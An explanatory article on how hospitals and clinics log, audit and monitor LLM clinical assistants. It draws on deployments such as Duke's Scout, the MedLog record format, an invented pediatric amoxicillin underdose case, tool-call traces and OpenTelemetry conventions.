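# Logging, audit trails and monitoring of LLM clinical assistants

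## What is an LLM clinical assistant, and what do logging, audit and monitoring mean for one?

An LLM clinical assistant is software that uses a large language model (LLM) to give health workers information or recommendations about patient care. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to instructions; ChatGPT runs on one. A doctor, nurse or community health worker asks the assistant a question, and it returns a summary of the patient's history, a laboratory result, a passage from a guideline, or advice on a test, diagnosis or treatment. Many assistants read the patient's chart directly from the electronic health record (EHR), the system where a hospital or clinic keeps it.

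Some of these answers will be wrong, and a health worker may act on a wrong answer before anyone notices. Logging, audit and monitoring let a hospital or clinic find out afterwards what the assistant did, who acted on it, and whether errors are becoming more common.

### What the assistants do in 2026

Large hospitals mostly use assistants to find and condense information. Duke University Health System in North Carolina opened its assistant, Scout, to 8,306 clinicians' accounts on 9 July 2026, after a trial and a limited launch. Scout searches a single patient's record and attaches citations to the claims in its answer. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users in the eleven months to 6 August 2026. About 40% of the tasks asked for a summary or synthesis.

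Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. The assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, has a wider range of uses. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports 14,910 conversations by 1,028 users between 8 May and 13 October 2025. Requests for specific information made up 36.8% of the conversations and clinical decision support 11.0%. Hospitals can also buy a ready-made product. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announces a link between ChatGPT and Epic, a commercial EHR, with seven American health systems and hospitals as launch partners.

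Primary care clinics have begun to test assistants too. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Penda Health's clinics in Kenya have tried AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes in the background and flags possible mistakes. Rwanda plans to test AI tools in more than 50 clinics, according to AP's *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026). The country has one health worker for every 1,000 patients, while the recommended number is four, so a clinician there may have no colleague nearby to question a doubtful recommendation.

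An assistant that only summarises can still cause a treatment error. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke evaluating a Scout task that drafts discharge summaries found that the model occasionally misread written descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The output looked plausible, and Yeh and colleagues note that only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the mistake. Duke caught it before any affected summary entered a chart, and changed the instructions so that Scout copies medication details word for word and does not calculate doses.

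### How an assistant produces an answer

In the Brussels assistant that Griot and colleagues describe, the clinician types a question into a chat window inside Epic. The software adds other text to the question to form the prompt, which it sends to the model. The prompt contains the current date, the clinician's name and role, and data from the chart such as the patient's age, allergies, chronic conditions and medications. The software fetches the chart data through FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, and labels each clinical item with its recording date so that the model can flag information that may be outdated. It then adds up to 20 documents from the chart, within a limit of 50,000 characters.

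The model, Qwen3-235B, runs on the hospital's own server. If it needs medical literature, it makes a tool call, a request to other software, in this case a search engine. The search engine returns a list of documents, another call to the model picks three, and the software passes those three back to the model as the result. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, because the model answers from documents the system has just looked up as well as from its training. The answer appears in the chat window with a list of sources, and the clinician can open the sources, rate the answer or ask again. One question can therefore set off several model calls and draw on dozens of documents.

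Tools can also query the EHR. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4.1 to the database at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo through a set of tools and tested it on six infection-control tasks. The model consistently chose and ran the correct tools, but the test covered only eight patients, all past cases. Some connections only read data. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the plugin cannot place orders or change the chart, and clinicians should check the source record and its dates before relying on an answer.

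Stanford's assistant answers clinicians' questions and also runs fixed prompts over defined groups of patients, for example to find people who could move to another care setting. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a description by the assistant's developers, attributes 60% of usage to automated connections with other software and 40% to the screen inside the EHR, so a log that covered only that screen would miss most of the usage.

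### An example: amoxicillin for a four-year-old

An invented case shows how these parts can combine to cause an error. A clinical officer at a small clinic sees a four-year-old with a cough and fast breathing, and diagnoses pneumonia. (According to WEMU, clinical officers in Kenya see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do.) The child has no danger signs, such as convulsions or an inability to drink.

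The clinical officer asks the assistant for a treatment. The assistant makes a tool call to the EHR for the child's weight and receives 13 kg, measured 14 months ago. It retrieves a treatment guideline, calculates a dose of the antibiotic amoxicillin, and recommends two 250 mg tablets twice a day for five days. The clinical officer accepts the recommendation. The child now weighs 16 kg, but nobody has entered a newer weight in the chart.

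The guideline in this case is the childhood illness chart of the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF for health facilities. Pakistan's Ministry of National Health Services' *Integrated Management of Neonatal & Childhood Illness* (2019), a national adaptation of that chart, gives these doses:

| Age or weight | 250 mg tablets per dose, twice a day for five days |
|---|---|
| 2 months up to 12 months (4 to under 10 kg) | 1 |
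| 12 months up to 3 years (10 to under 14 kg) | 2 |
| 3 years up to 5 years (14 to 19 kg) | 3 |

At 16 kg the child should receive three tablets per dose. WHO's evidence summaries (2014) recommend at least 40 mg/kg of amoxicillin in each dose for pneumonia with fast breathing, and WHO (2024) kept the same figure for children whose chest wall also draws in as they breathe. Two tablets contain 500 mg, which is 38 mg/kg for a 13 kg child, close to the target, but only 31 mg/kg for a 16 kg child. Three tablets would give the 16 kg child 47 mg/kg. At two tablets per dose, the child takes 20 tablets over five days instead of 30.

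The right dose for the child's age, four, was three tablets. A check that compared the age with the recorded weight could have caught the conflict.

Whether two tablets count as an error also depends on the guideline. A quick reference guide from WHO (2014) includes a simpler chart for community health workers, which gives a dose of two tablets for any weight from 10 to 19 kg. On that chart, the old and new weights lead to the same dose. A reviewer who does not know which chart the assistant retrieved cannot tell whether it misapplied the guideline or followed a different one.

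### Log, audit trail and monitoring

A log is a stored collection of event records that shows what happened. The software writes one record each time it calls the model, uses a tool or receives a response from a person. For the pneumonia case, the log would contain the request for the weight, the reply of 13 kg with its date, the guideline, the calculation, the recommendation and the acceptance. Scout, for example, logs each task as an event that belongs to one user, one patient record, one response and one set of citations.

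An audit trail has to meet a higher standard than a log. Its records must be linked and time-ordered so that an outsider can reconstruct the events and establish who was responsible for each of them. Separate entries for a weight, a dose and an acceptance are not an audit trail unless someone can show that they belong to the same consultation and were not altered later. Duke's Scout already kept logs when the health system's security office reviewed it between January and April 2026, but the review found that the audit logging needed to be independently verifiable. The developers responded by sending the prompts and responses to a separate Duke system that indexes logs containing health information.

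"Responsible" here means only that the trail can identify the person who entered the old weight, the software version that used it and the clinician who accepted the dose. People have to judge how much blame to assign to each.

Monitoring is repeated measurement of a deployed system, with a rule for when someone must act. It can show whether performance is getting worse, which no single case can. The clinic in the example might measure, every week, the share of children's doses that the assistant calculated from a weight more than three months old. If the share rose above 5%, a named person would have to investigate. (Both thresholds are invented.) Without such a rule, no one would have a duty to respond to the increase.

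Testing before launch cannot replace monitoring. OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 clinical uses of ChatGPT with EHR data. This is the company's own figure, and it describes the product and cases as they were when tested. A hospital still has to find out whether the result holds for its own patients and after the next model change.

All of this depends on what the software records at the time. Duke assigns an identifier to every saved prompt that staff reuse and logs each use with the response and citations. Yeh and colleagues report that these records helped the team reassess prompts after model changes and identify users whom a defect might have affected. If the log in the pneumonia case had omitted the date of the weight, a reviewer would have to look for it in the chart, where someone may have added or corrected measurements since.

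### Why EHR access logs are not enough

Hospitals with an EHR already keep one kind of log. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes it as a chronological record of who used the system, when, from where and what they did, including viewing, entering and changing data. Hospitals have historically used these logs to investigate security breaches, as *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* explains. The literature calls them audit logs or audit trails, but "access log" is clearer because it distinguishes them from an assistant's audit trail.

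*Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* reproduces sample rows from Epic, each with a worker, a patient, an action and a time. In the same format, the access log for the pneumonia case might look like this:

| Time | Worker | Patient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A | 1 | Chart opened |
| 10:04 | A | 1 | Measurements viewed |
| 10:07 | A | 1 | Medication order entered |

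These rows show that the clinical officer was in the right chart at the right time, but they do not contain the prompt, the guideline or the recommendation. A clinician who worked out the two-tablet dose without help would leave the same rows as one who accepted the assistant's advice.

The EHR may also record the assistant's chart requests under the clinician's name, depending on how it labels them. In Brussels the assistant reads the chart with an access token that Epic issues for the individual user, and OpenAI's link relies on each clinician's own Epic sign-in. An investigator might therefore conclude from the row for 10:04 that the clinical officer had looked at the old weight and its date, when only the assistant had retrieved them.

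Adding a record of when the assistant was in use would help only a little. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, a study of what physicians did after opening alerts, cautions that an action soon after an alert does not prove that the alert caused it. It also warns that some sites store access logs only for a limited period. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out that EHR audit logs do not capture the use of AI models, and propose MedLog, a common format for recording that use.

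Even a good log of the assistant will leave gaps. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of research using EHR logs, found 22 articles that said the logs miss activity outside the EHR, and 15 that called for qualitative methods to understand the context and motivation of the work. If the clinical officer weighed the child, read 16 kg and never typed it in, neither the EHR log nor the assistant's log would contain the measurement.

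### Who has an interest in the record

The child's parents would want to know what dose the child received and why it was too low. The clinical officer would be most concerned with what the screen displayed at the moment of acceptance, especially whether the date of the weight was visible. Such a record can protect a clinician or expose them to blame, and it may also be used for purposes other than safety. At Duke, Scout's users acknowledge an agreement under which the health system logs their usage for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development.

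The clinic network is the deployer, the organisation that uses the assistant. It needs to find other children whose doses were based on old weights. The provider, which develops or sells the assistant, needs to know whether its software ignored the date or the clinic's system failed to supply it. The two may disagree, since each has a reason to blame the other. Sometimes the provider and deployer are the same organisation. Saint-Luc, for example, developed its own assistant and notified it to the Belgian medicines agency as an in-house medical device.

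A regulator would ask whether the same fault could occur wherever the product is used, while a court would want evidence about this child's consultation. Lawyers already use EHR audit trails in malpractice cases, and after an underdose like this one they would have good reason to ask for the assistant's records too.

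## What should the record of one query and answer contain?

Noori and colleagues propose a detailed record format called MedLog, modelled on syslog, a protocol that computers and network devices use to send event messages to a central server. Software creates one MedLog record each time it calls a model. Each record has nine fields: header, model instance, user, target, inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. MedLog is a research proposal with four pilots, not an adopted standard, but its fields make a useful checklist for any log.

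### The nine fields

The header holds the time, the server, the version of the MedLog format and a unique identifier for the event. It lets a reviewer put events in order, for example to find out whether the assistant read a patient's weight before or after someone corrected it. In clinics that work offline, the clock on a tablet may be wrong, so the header should hold both the tablet's time and the time when the server received the record.

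The model instance field records the model, its version and a reference to its documentation. If a hospital learns that one version miscalculates doses, it can use this field to find which patients to check instead of having to check everyone.

Under MedLog, the record of the user must identify at least the software process that made the call, and should also identify the person behind it where possible. In the pneumonia case, these would be the assistant's service and the clinical officer it acted for. A record that named only the clinical officer would not distinguish the officer's actions from the software's, a problem that EHR access logs can also have. Noori and colleagues note that naming one responsible clinician is harder on a hospital ward, where teams share the work, than in outpatient care.

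The target field usually identifies the patient, so a reviewer can find all the advice the assistant gave about that patient. When a prompt uses several patients' charts, MLflow's *Prove HIPAA AI Logging Works*, a guide from a software project, recommends one audit row for each patient record, so a prompt that uses three charts produces three rows. MedLog instead creates one record per model call. An assistant like Stanford's, which runs prompts over groups of patients, would have to list every patient in that record, or a search for one of them could miss it.

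Inputs are everything the model received, and outputs are what it gave to people. A reviewer needs both to tell whether an error came from the data or the model. If the log contained only the advice to give two tablets, nobody could tell whether the model had received a weight of 13 kg and applied the guideline correctly, or received 16 kg and applied it incorrectly.

Internal artifacts are things the software fetches or produces while preparing an answer, such as retrieved documents, confidence scores and the model's written reasoning. They help engineers find the step where an error arose. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an experimental system that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave to each option, so that reviewers can trace a missed diagnosis step by step. The researchers tested it only on past cases and do not yet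 know how clinicians would use such a record. Written reasoning needs caution because the model generates it like any other text, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

The outcomes field records what clinicians did and what happened to the patient. Without it, a hospital cannot distinguish errors that reached patients from errors that clinicians caught. It is hard to fill in because a result may appear months later in another organisation's system, and a clinician may do what the assistant recommended for unrelated reasons. Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong each link is between the assistant's advice and what followed. A clinician's statement that she acted on the advice would count for more than an order placed a few minutes after it.

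The feedback field holds the user's ratings and comments, which can reveal problems that no automatic check covers. It is often empty. Griot and colleagues found that the volume of feedback fell when the Brussels assistant moved from pilot to routine use, so an empty field does not mean that the user was satisfied.

Outcomes and feedback also overlap. MedLog's definition puts clinical actions under outcomes, but the pilot in Vietnam used the feedback field to record whether clinicians had handled or ignored an alert. Two hospitals could both follow MedLog and record the same acceptance in different fields, so anyone combining their logs would have to check for this first.

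### How messages build up a record

MedLog assembles each record from several messages because some of these fields are still empty when the model starts work, and a call may fail before it produces an answer. The first message, sent when the call begins, contains the header, model, user, target and inputs, and creates an event identifier. Later messages use that identifier to add the remaining fields as they become available.

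The *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)*, an early specification from Zitnik Lab, the Harvard group that leads the project, defines five kinds of message: the start of a call, an internal artifact, content shown to a person, an outcome, and feedback. Messages can't be changed once written, so a wrongly entered outcome has to be corrected in a further message, and the mistake stays in the log.

If the connection to the model had dropped just after the clinical officer asked about the child with pneumonia, the log would still contain the question, the weight and the time. Software that wrote a record only after a successful answer would have logged none of this.

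But a start message with no output after it could mean that the model failed, or that the answer reached the screen and the message about it was lost. None of the five message types is specifically for errors. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of clinical LLMs, saves an error status with every response, and a clinic's log should do the same.

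Outcome messages can arrive weeks later if they carry the right identifier. In the specification, every message has its own identifier, and a separate field (parent_event_id) identifies the earlier message it adds to. The specification does not mark this field or the identifier that links all the steps of a run as required, so a message that lacks both would pass the format check but belong to no record. A deployer should make the parent field compulsory for every message after the first.

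Logging should not delay care. Noori and colleagues recommend sending the messages in the background so that logging never holds back an answer. Where the network is unreliable, the device can store its records and send them when the connection returns. Until then the only copy is on the device, so the records are lost if it breaks.

### What an LLM adds

An LLM's answer depends on text that the clinician never sees and partly on chance, whereas a conventional risk score always gives the same number for the same data. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a method for reviewing individual failures of clinical AI. They warn that a failure may depend on the prompt, hidden instructions, model settings, source data, the user's role or the interface design, and can be hard to reproduce.

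The log therefore needs the whole prompt, including the chart data that the software added and the developer's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt. Suppose the system prompt in the pneumonia case included an instruction to use the most recent weight in the chart, and the model followed it. A reviewer who saw only the clinical officer's question would think the model had used an old measurement without being instructed to.

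The record should also identify exactly which passages the assistant retrieved. A guideline's title is not enough, because publishers issue new editions and WHO has more than one dosing chart for childhood pneumonia. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose storing details of each source's origin in the assistant's library and logging which evidence the assistant retrieved. Their design has no prototype yet. In MedLog, retrieved text belongs under internal artifacts, an optional field that should be compulsory for assistants that base their advice on guidelines.

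The element of chance comes from the way an LLM writes. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives each candidate token a score z, and the software then draws one at random. The probability of drawing candidate i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Imagine that the only candidates are "two" and "three", and that "two" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "two" 73% of the time. At 0.5, it does so 88% of the time. A reviewer who reruns the prompt and gets "three" has not shown that the log is wrong.

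The record should include the temperature and any other sampling settings, but these do not make an answer repeatable. In MedLog's San Diego pilot, which drew seven answers from the same model each time, pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. A hospital has to keep the original answer because it cannot count on generating it again.

The exact model version matters because a provider can put a new model behind an unchanged product name. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for developers of hiring software, including whether the logs identify each call to an outside model and that model's version. A clinic whose assistant runs on a provider's servers should ask the same question. It may not always get an answer, as the study that saves error statuses records the model version only "where available". Mui and colleagues would let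 a case review proceed without the version or the logs, but would note their absence as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness in governance that needs its own remedy.

The model's raw output can differ from what the screen shows. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests how well LLMs support clinical claims with quotations from guidelines. Under its instructions, which also say that users cannot see the model's reasoning, the model should end every claim with a marker containing a document identifier and a short quotation. The reader sees a superscript instead of the marker. A log of the raw output alone would include text that the clinician may never have read. If the model wrote that the weight was from March 2025 but the screen cut off that line, the raw output would make the clinical officer look careless. The log should keep both the raw output and the displayed text, and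 note whether any warning was hidden behind a button or further down the page.

### The pneumonia case as a record

The record of the final model call, which produced the recommendation, might look like this. All details are invented, and the identifiers are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Event 7f3a, run 51c0; 12 May 2026, 10:05:12; clinic server 4 |
| Model instance | Model M, version of 2 February 2026 |
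| User | Assistant service, acting for clinical officer A |
| Target | Patient 1 |
| Inputs | Hidden instructions, version 14; question: "Treatment for pneumonia with fast breathing, no danger signs?"; age 4 years; weight 13 kg, measured 10 March 2025; temperature 0.2 |
| Internal artifacts | Childhood illness chart for health facilities, 2019 edition, amoxicillin table: "10 to under 14 kg: 2 tablets"; calculation: 500 mg ÷ 13 kg = 38 mg/kg |
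| Outputs | Displayed at 10:05:20: "Amoxicillin 250 mg, 2 tablets twice a day for 5 days. Weight: 13 kg." |
| Outcomes | 10:07: order entered, same dose. Added 1 June: return visit, still coughing, weight 16 kg (linked only by patient and date) |
| Feedback | "Accept" pressed at 10:06:31; no rating or comment |

This record is enough to settle the likely dispute between the clinic and the provider. The inputs show that the clinic's system supplied the date of the weight. The assistant applied the guideline correctly to 13 kg but left the date out of its answer, so the clinical officer could not tell from the screen that the weight was 14 months old. The record also shows that the assistant had the child's age but did not point out that it conflicted with the weight.

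The entry for 1 June does not prove that the low dose caused the lasting cough. The child may have had a viral infection, which amoxicillin would not have cured at any dose.

The mg/kg figure is worth showing to the clinician as well as logging. Mui and colleagues analyse an illustrative case, also involving amoxicillin, in which an AI system recommended the antibiotic for a child's ear infection without calculating a specific dose from the child's weight. Their proposed remedies include checking the dose range and displaying the dose per kilogram.

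### Why changes need their own dated record

The record above refers to "hidden instructions, version 14". That is useful only if someone can still find out what version 14 was. Event records show which configuration was in use, and a separate change record has to show what each configuration contained, when it took effect and who approved it. For the clinic, part of it might look like this (again invented):

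| Date | Item | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2026 | Warning threshold | Warn about weights older than 18 months (previously 12) | Staff complained of too many warnings |
| 8 June 2026 | Hidden instructions, version 15 | State the date of any weight used for a dose | Review of a low dose |

The first row shows why no warning appeared on 12 May. Under the old threshold, a weight from 14 months earlier would have triggered one. No event record could show this, because each describes only a single call. The second row shows that the instruction to state the date of a weight did not yet exist on 12 May. Without that row, a reviewer who read the current instructions in July might conclude that the model had failed to follow them.

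Changes to the system also affect counts. During MedLog's pilot in an intensive care unit in Bern, the team decided to withhold alerts in the first hour after admission. Anyone who later compared monthly totals without knowing about the change could mistake the drop in alerts for an improvement in patients' health. A new model that writes longer answers or a revised prompt that makes the model more cautious can lead to similar mistakes.

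A provider may change a model without involving the deployer, so the deployer needs to be told of each change and its date. The change record should also include rejected and reversed changes. If a clinic tries version 15 of its instructions for two days and then returns to version 14, the events of those two days should be linked to version 15.

### Full text, pointers or hashes

A log can hold the text itself, a pointer to where the text is stored, or a hash of it. Full text is the most useful to a reviewer but the most expensive to store. Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog could produce gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day. Each extra copy of a patient's chart could also leak.

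With the full inputs, a reviewer can also test what caused an error. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* suggests removing results from a chart to find out which ones a system relied on. In the pneumonia case, the reviewer could change 13 kg to 16 kg and run the prompt again several times. If the answer became three tablets, the old weight would be the likely cause. The test works only while the provider still offers the old model version.

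A pointer is an identifier that leads to an item in the EHR or another database. The developers in Bern chose pointers because they could add logging with few changes to the existing system. Each of their log records pointed to the relevant cells in the database.

A pointer can return different data after the chart changes, depending on how specific it is. If a reviewer opens the pneumonia case on 2 June, the day after the return visit, a pointer to the patient's latest weight returns 16 kg. The reviewer sees a recommendation of two tablets for a 16 kg child and concludes that the model misread the guideline. A pointer to the specific measurement of 10 March 2025 still returns 13 kg, unless someone has since edited that entry. If a nurse has corrected a typing error in it, for example, the pointer returns the corrected weight, which the assistant never received.

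FHIR allows a pointer to name one version of an item, but an EHR does not have to keep old versions. Replacing the system can also cause problems. When the hospital in Bern moved to a new data management system in 2024, before the pilot, the team had to revise how it matched the hospital's data to the models. Pointers written before such a move would need the same work.

MLflow recommends logging hashes of prompts and responses instead of their text, to limit the exposure of patient data. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a different one. Nobody can turn the code back into the text.

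An auditor who has only a hash can check a copy that someone else has kept but cannot recover a lost one. If the provider produced a prompt and claimed that the assistant had used it on 12 May, the auditor could use the hash to confirm or refute the claim. If nobody had kept the prompt, the hash would show only that there had been one. Hashes also protect short values poorly. Anyone who knows that a hash stands for a child's weight can hash 10.0 kg, 10.1 kg and so on until one matches.

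| Stored in the log | What an auditor can reconstruct | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The data, instructions and answer as they were | High storage costs; a leak exposes patient data |
| Pointer to the EHR | The item as it stands in the chart today, or as it was if the EHR keeps old versions | Edits, deletions or a new EHR can change or break the result |
| Hash only | Whether a text from elsewhere matches the original exactly | Nothing to read if no copy survives |

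A deployer can combine them. The study that saves error statuses keeps its prompts as plain text files and puts a hash of the prompt in each record. A clinic could likewise store each version of its hidden instructions once and log only the hash, since the same instructions recur in thousands of records. For long documents in the chart, it could log a pointer to locate the document and a hash to check whether it has changed since, though the hash can't recover the earlier text.

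The log should contain the full text of the few items that determine a dose. In the pneumonia case, these are the age, the weight and its date, the guideline passage, and the answer as displayed, which together fill a few lines.

### Has anyone adopted MedLog?

Zitnik Lab's notice *MedLog* (28 June 2026) describes an open protocol with four pilots in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. No hospital, EHR vendor or regulator appears to have announced adopting it between then and December 2026. Employees of Epic, Microsoft and Penda Health are among the paper's co-authors, but that does not commit those organisations to using the protocol.

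None of the pilots involved an assistant that answers clinicians' questions. The only pilot that used an LLM, in San Diego, used it to extract information for reports on the quality of sepsis care. Noori and colleagues say that future work should demonstrate MedLog on generative systems and multi-step agents. They add that the field still has to agree on standards for exchanging the records.

There is at least one rival scheme for documenting clinical AI decisions, which Adebayo, Apalowo and Makanjuola (2026) set out in *OMP Domain Profile* on behalf of a company, Veridom. The profile is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, with an expiry date of 7 October 2026. A hospital that buys an assistant therefore cannot just ask for standard logs and has to list in the contract what each record must contain.

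For clinics with little equipment, Noori and colleagues suggest starting with three fields: header, model instance and outputs. But the project's own specification requires the first message to include the user, target and inputs as well. The three fields would also be too few for the pneumonia case, because the record would show which model version recommended two tablets and when, but not the patient's weight, on which the dose was based. Even a clinic that starts small should add the weight, its date and the edition of the guideline.

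## How are tool calls and multi-step runs recorded?

The sample record of the pneumonia case describes only the model call that produced the recommendation. Before that call, the assistant had looked up the child's weight, found a guideline and calculated a dose. A fault in any of these steps could have led to the wrong number of tablets, so a reviewer needs a record of each step and a way to connect them.

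### Why one question leads to many calls

An LLM only produces text, so it cannot open a chart itself. To get a child's weight, it writes a request that names a tool and the data to look for. The assistant's software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then writes an answer or requests another tool. A question that needs three tools, one after the other, takes four model calls.

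Some systems also ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. MedLog's San Diego pilot worked this way, and Noori and colleagues logged a median of 63 model calls per patient, although the model had at most 17 different questions to answer.

All the steps that follow from one request form a run, and the linked record of them is its trace. Each step has an identifier of its own, an identifier for the run, and a parent identifier, which names the step that started it. With the parent identifiers, a reviewer can arrange the steps as a tree. For the pneumonia case, the tree might look like this (the details are invented):

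```
Run 51c0: "Treatment for pneumonia with fast breathing...?"
|
|-- 10:04:55  Model call 2b10: requests the weight
|     |-- 10:04:57  Tool call 2b11: weight lookup -> 13 kg
|
|-- 10:04:59  Model call 4c20: requests a guideline
|     |-- 10:05:01  Tool call 4c21: guideline search -> amoxicillin table
|
|-- 10:05:05  Model call 6d30: requests a dose calculation
|     |-- 10:05:08  Tool call 6d31: 500 mg / 13 kg = 38 mg/kg
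|
|-- 10:05:12  Model call 7f3a: writes the final answer
```

The weight lookup has the parent identifier 2b10 because model call 2b10 requested it. A search for run 51c0 finds all seven steps, even if another clinician was using the assistant in the same minute. With only timestamps, a reviewer might match another child's weight to this dose.

A parent identifier does not show where a step got its data. The parent of the dose calculation is model call 6d30, but the 13 kg came from the weight lookup, event 2b11, on a different branch, so the record of the calculation should also name that event as the source of the weight.

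Some steps may be missing from the tree, depending on where the logging software is placed. Noori and colleagues suggest placing it at a gateway that all model calls pass through, which requires no change to the models. The gateway would record the 13 kg when it appeared in the next prompt, but not which tool fetched it or whether an earlier attempt failed. To capture those details, the developer also has to add logging around the tools, as Noori and colleagues recommend.

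Storing a full trace of every run can be expensive. MedLog lets a hospital keep short records of all calls and detailed traces of only some, such as a random sample, runs after a major update, or runs that meet a risk rule. A risk rule could easily have missed the pneumonia case, just as the clinic's raised warning threshold did. Keeping the trace of every run is safer for an assistant that recommends doses.

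### What the record of a tool call needs

The record of the weight lookup might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Event 2b11, run 51c0, parent 2b10 |
| Tool and version | Weight lookup, version 3 |
| Arguments | Patient 1, most recent weight |
| Returned data | 13 kg, from chart item 88, version 1 |
| Times | Measured 10 March 2025; fetched 12 May 2026, 10:04:57 |
| Errors and retries | No errors, first attempt |
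| Permission | Read-only access to measurements, access token no. 19 |
| Who ran it | Assistant service, on behalf of clinical officer A |

The arguments are the details the model sends with its request. Here they specified the most recent weight, with no limit on how old it could be, which is why the assistant received such an old one. With a limit of 12 months, the tool would have returned nothing, and the assistant could have asked the clinical officer to weigh the child.

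The tool's version matters because tools change too. If one version of a dose calculator rounds up to whole tablets and the next rounds down, the same patient weight can lead to different advice.

The record needs the time of the measurement as well as the time of the lookup. In this case, the lookup took place seconds before the recommendation, so a log with only that time would make the weight look current. The time of the chart entry can't replace the measurement time, because a nurse may enter the weight days after weighing the child.

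The log should record errors separately because a failed lookup can look like an empty result. Suppose the assistant checks a child's allergies before it recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. If the connection fails and the tool returns an empty list, the model may conclude that the child has no allergies. The log should distinguish "no allergies recorded" from "lookup failed". It should also keep each retry as a separate event, because a second attempt may reach a different source, such as an old copy of the guideline on the clinic's tablet.

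The recorded permission shows whether the assistant was allowed to access the data. The log should contain only a reference to the access token, because anyone who found the token itself could use it to access the chart until the token expired.

As with a model call, the record should identify both the software and the person it acted for. If there is no such person at the time of the run, such as when a hospital's software checks a whole ward overnight, the record should identify the scheduled job and the person or team responsible for it.

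### Reading the chart and changing it

The log should label each tool call as a read or a write, and the assistant should need separate permissions for reading and writing. A call that reads the chart can expose private data or return the wrong item, but it doesn't change the chart, whereas a call that writes to the chart or places an order can harm a patient directly. OpenAI's Epic plugin avoids that risk because it cannot write.

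When a tool call writes to the EHR, the record should also contain the exact change, any value it replaced, and the EHR's confirmation with the new item's identifier. Without the old value, nobody can be sure of restoring the chart after a mistake.

If a clinician has to approve the change, the log should link the approval to the exact text the clinician saw. Suppose the clinical officer approves two amoxicillin tablets per dose, and the software then switches to syrup because the pharmacy has run out of tablets. The log should not show the syrup as approved, because the officer approved only the tablets.

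Retries are more dangerous for writes than for reads. If the connection drops just after the assistant sends an order, the software cannot tell whether the EHR received it. Sending the order again may create a second one, and the patient could receive twice the dose. The usual remedy is to give the order a request identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so that the EHR can detect and ignore repeats. The log should include that identifier and any orders the EHR refused.

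Some tools only prepare an order for a clinician to sign. The log should record the draft and the signed order as separate events, because an unsigned draft never reaches the patient.

### OpenTelemetry: a format for traces

No single standard covers everything in these records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs and traces, comes closest to covering the run itself. It calls the record of one step a span, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for model calls, document searches and tool calls.

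A span for a model call has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that responded. The request might name "gpt-4" while the response comes from "gpt-4-0613", a specific version. This helps a clinic whose provider changes the model without changing the name.

But the default settings are unsuitable for a clinical audit trail. Under the conventions, software should not record prompts and answers unless the deployer chooses to, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is optional too. If a clinic used the defaults, its log would show that a weight lookup took place at 10:04:57, but not that it returned 13 kg.

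OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. As of April 2026, its documentation still listed a common format for those references as a to-do.

The tool span also lacks fields for the tool's version, the permission, the person and the time of a measurement, so the deployer has to add them. Some tools may produce no span at all. For example, a dose calculator written by a clinic network's own programmer could easily go unlogged. The conventions note that applications often run tools in their own code, and encourage developers to add logging by hand where automatic logging does not reach.

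OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.37 renamed the provider field, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.40 added document searches. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

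A search for an old field name may therefore find nothing after an upgrade. Two products can also use different names for the same field, because OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing software not to switch to the new names by default. A clinic should note which version of the conventions each of its systems follows.

### W3C PROV and FHIR: where data came from and who used it

W3C PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard, describes the origin of data with three concepts. An entity is a thing, such as the recorded weight. An activity is something that happens, such as the dose calculation. An agent is someone or something responsible for the activity, such as the clinical officer or the assistant.

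PROV can represent that the calculation used the weight of 13 kg, that it generated the figure of 38 mg/kg, and that the assistant acted on behalf of the clinical officer. The first is the link that the parent identifiers in the tree cannot show. However, PROV does not specify which clinical events to record.

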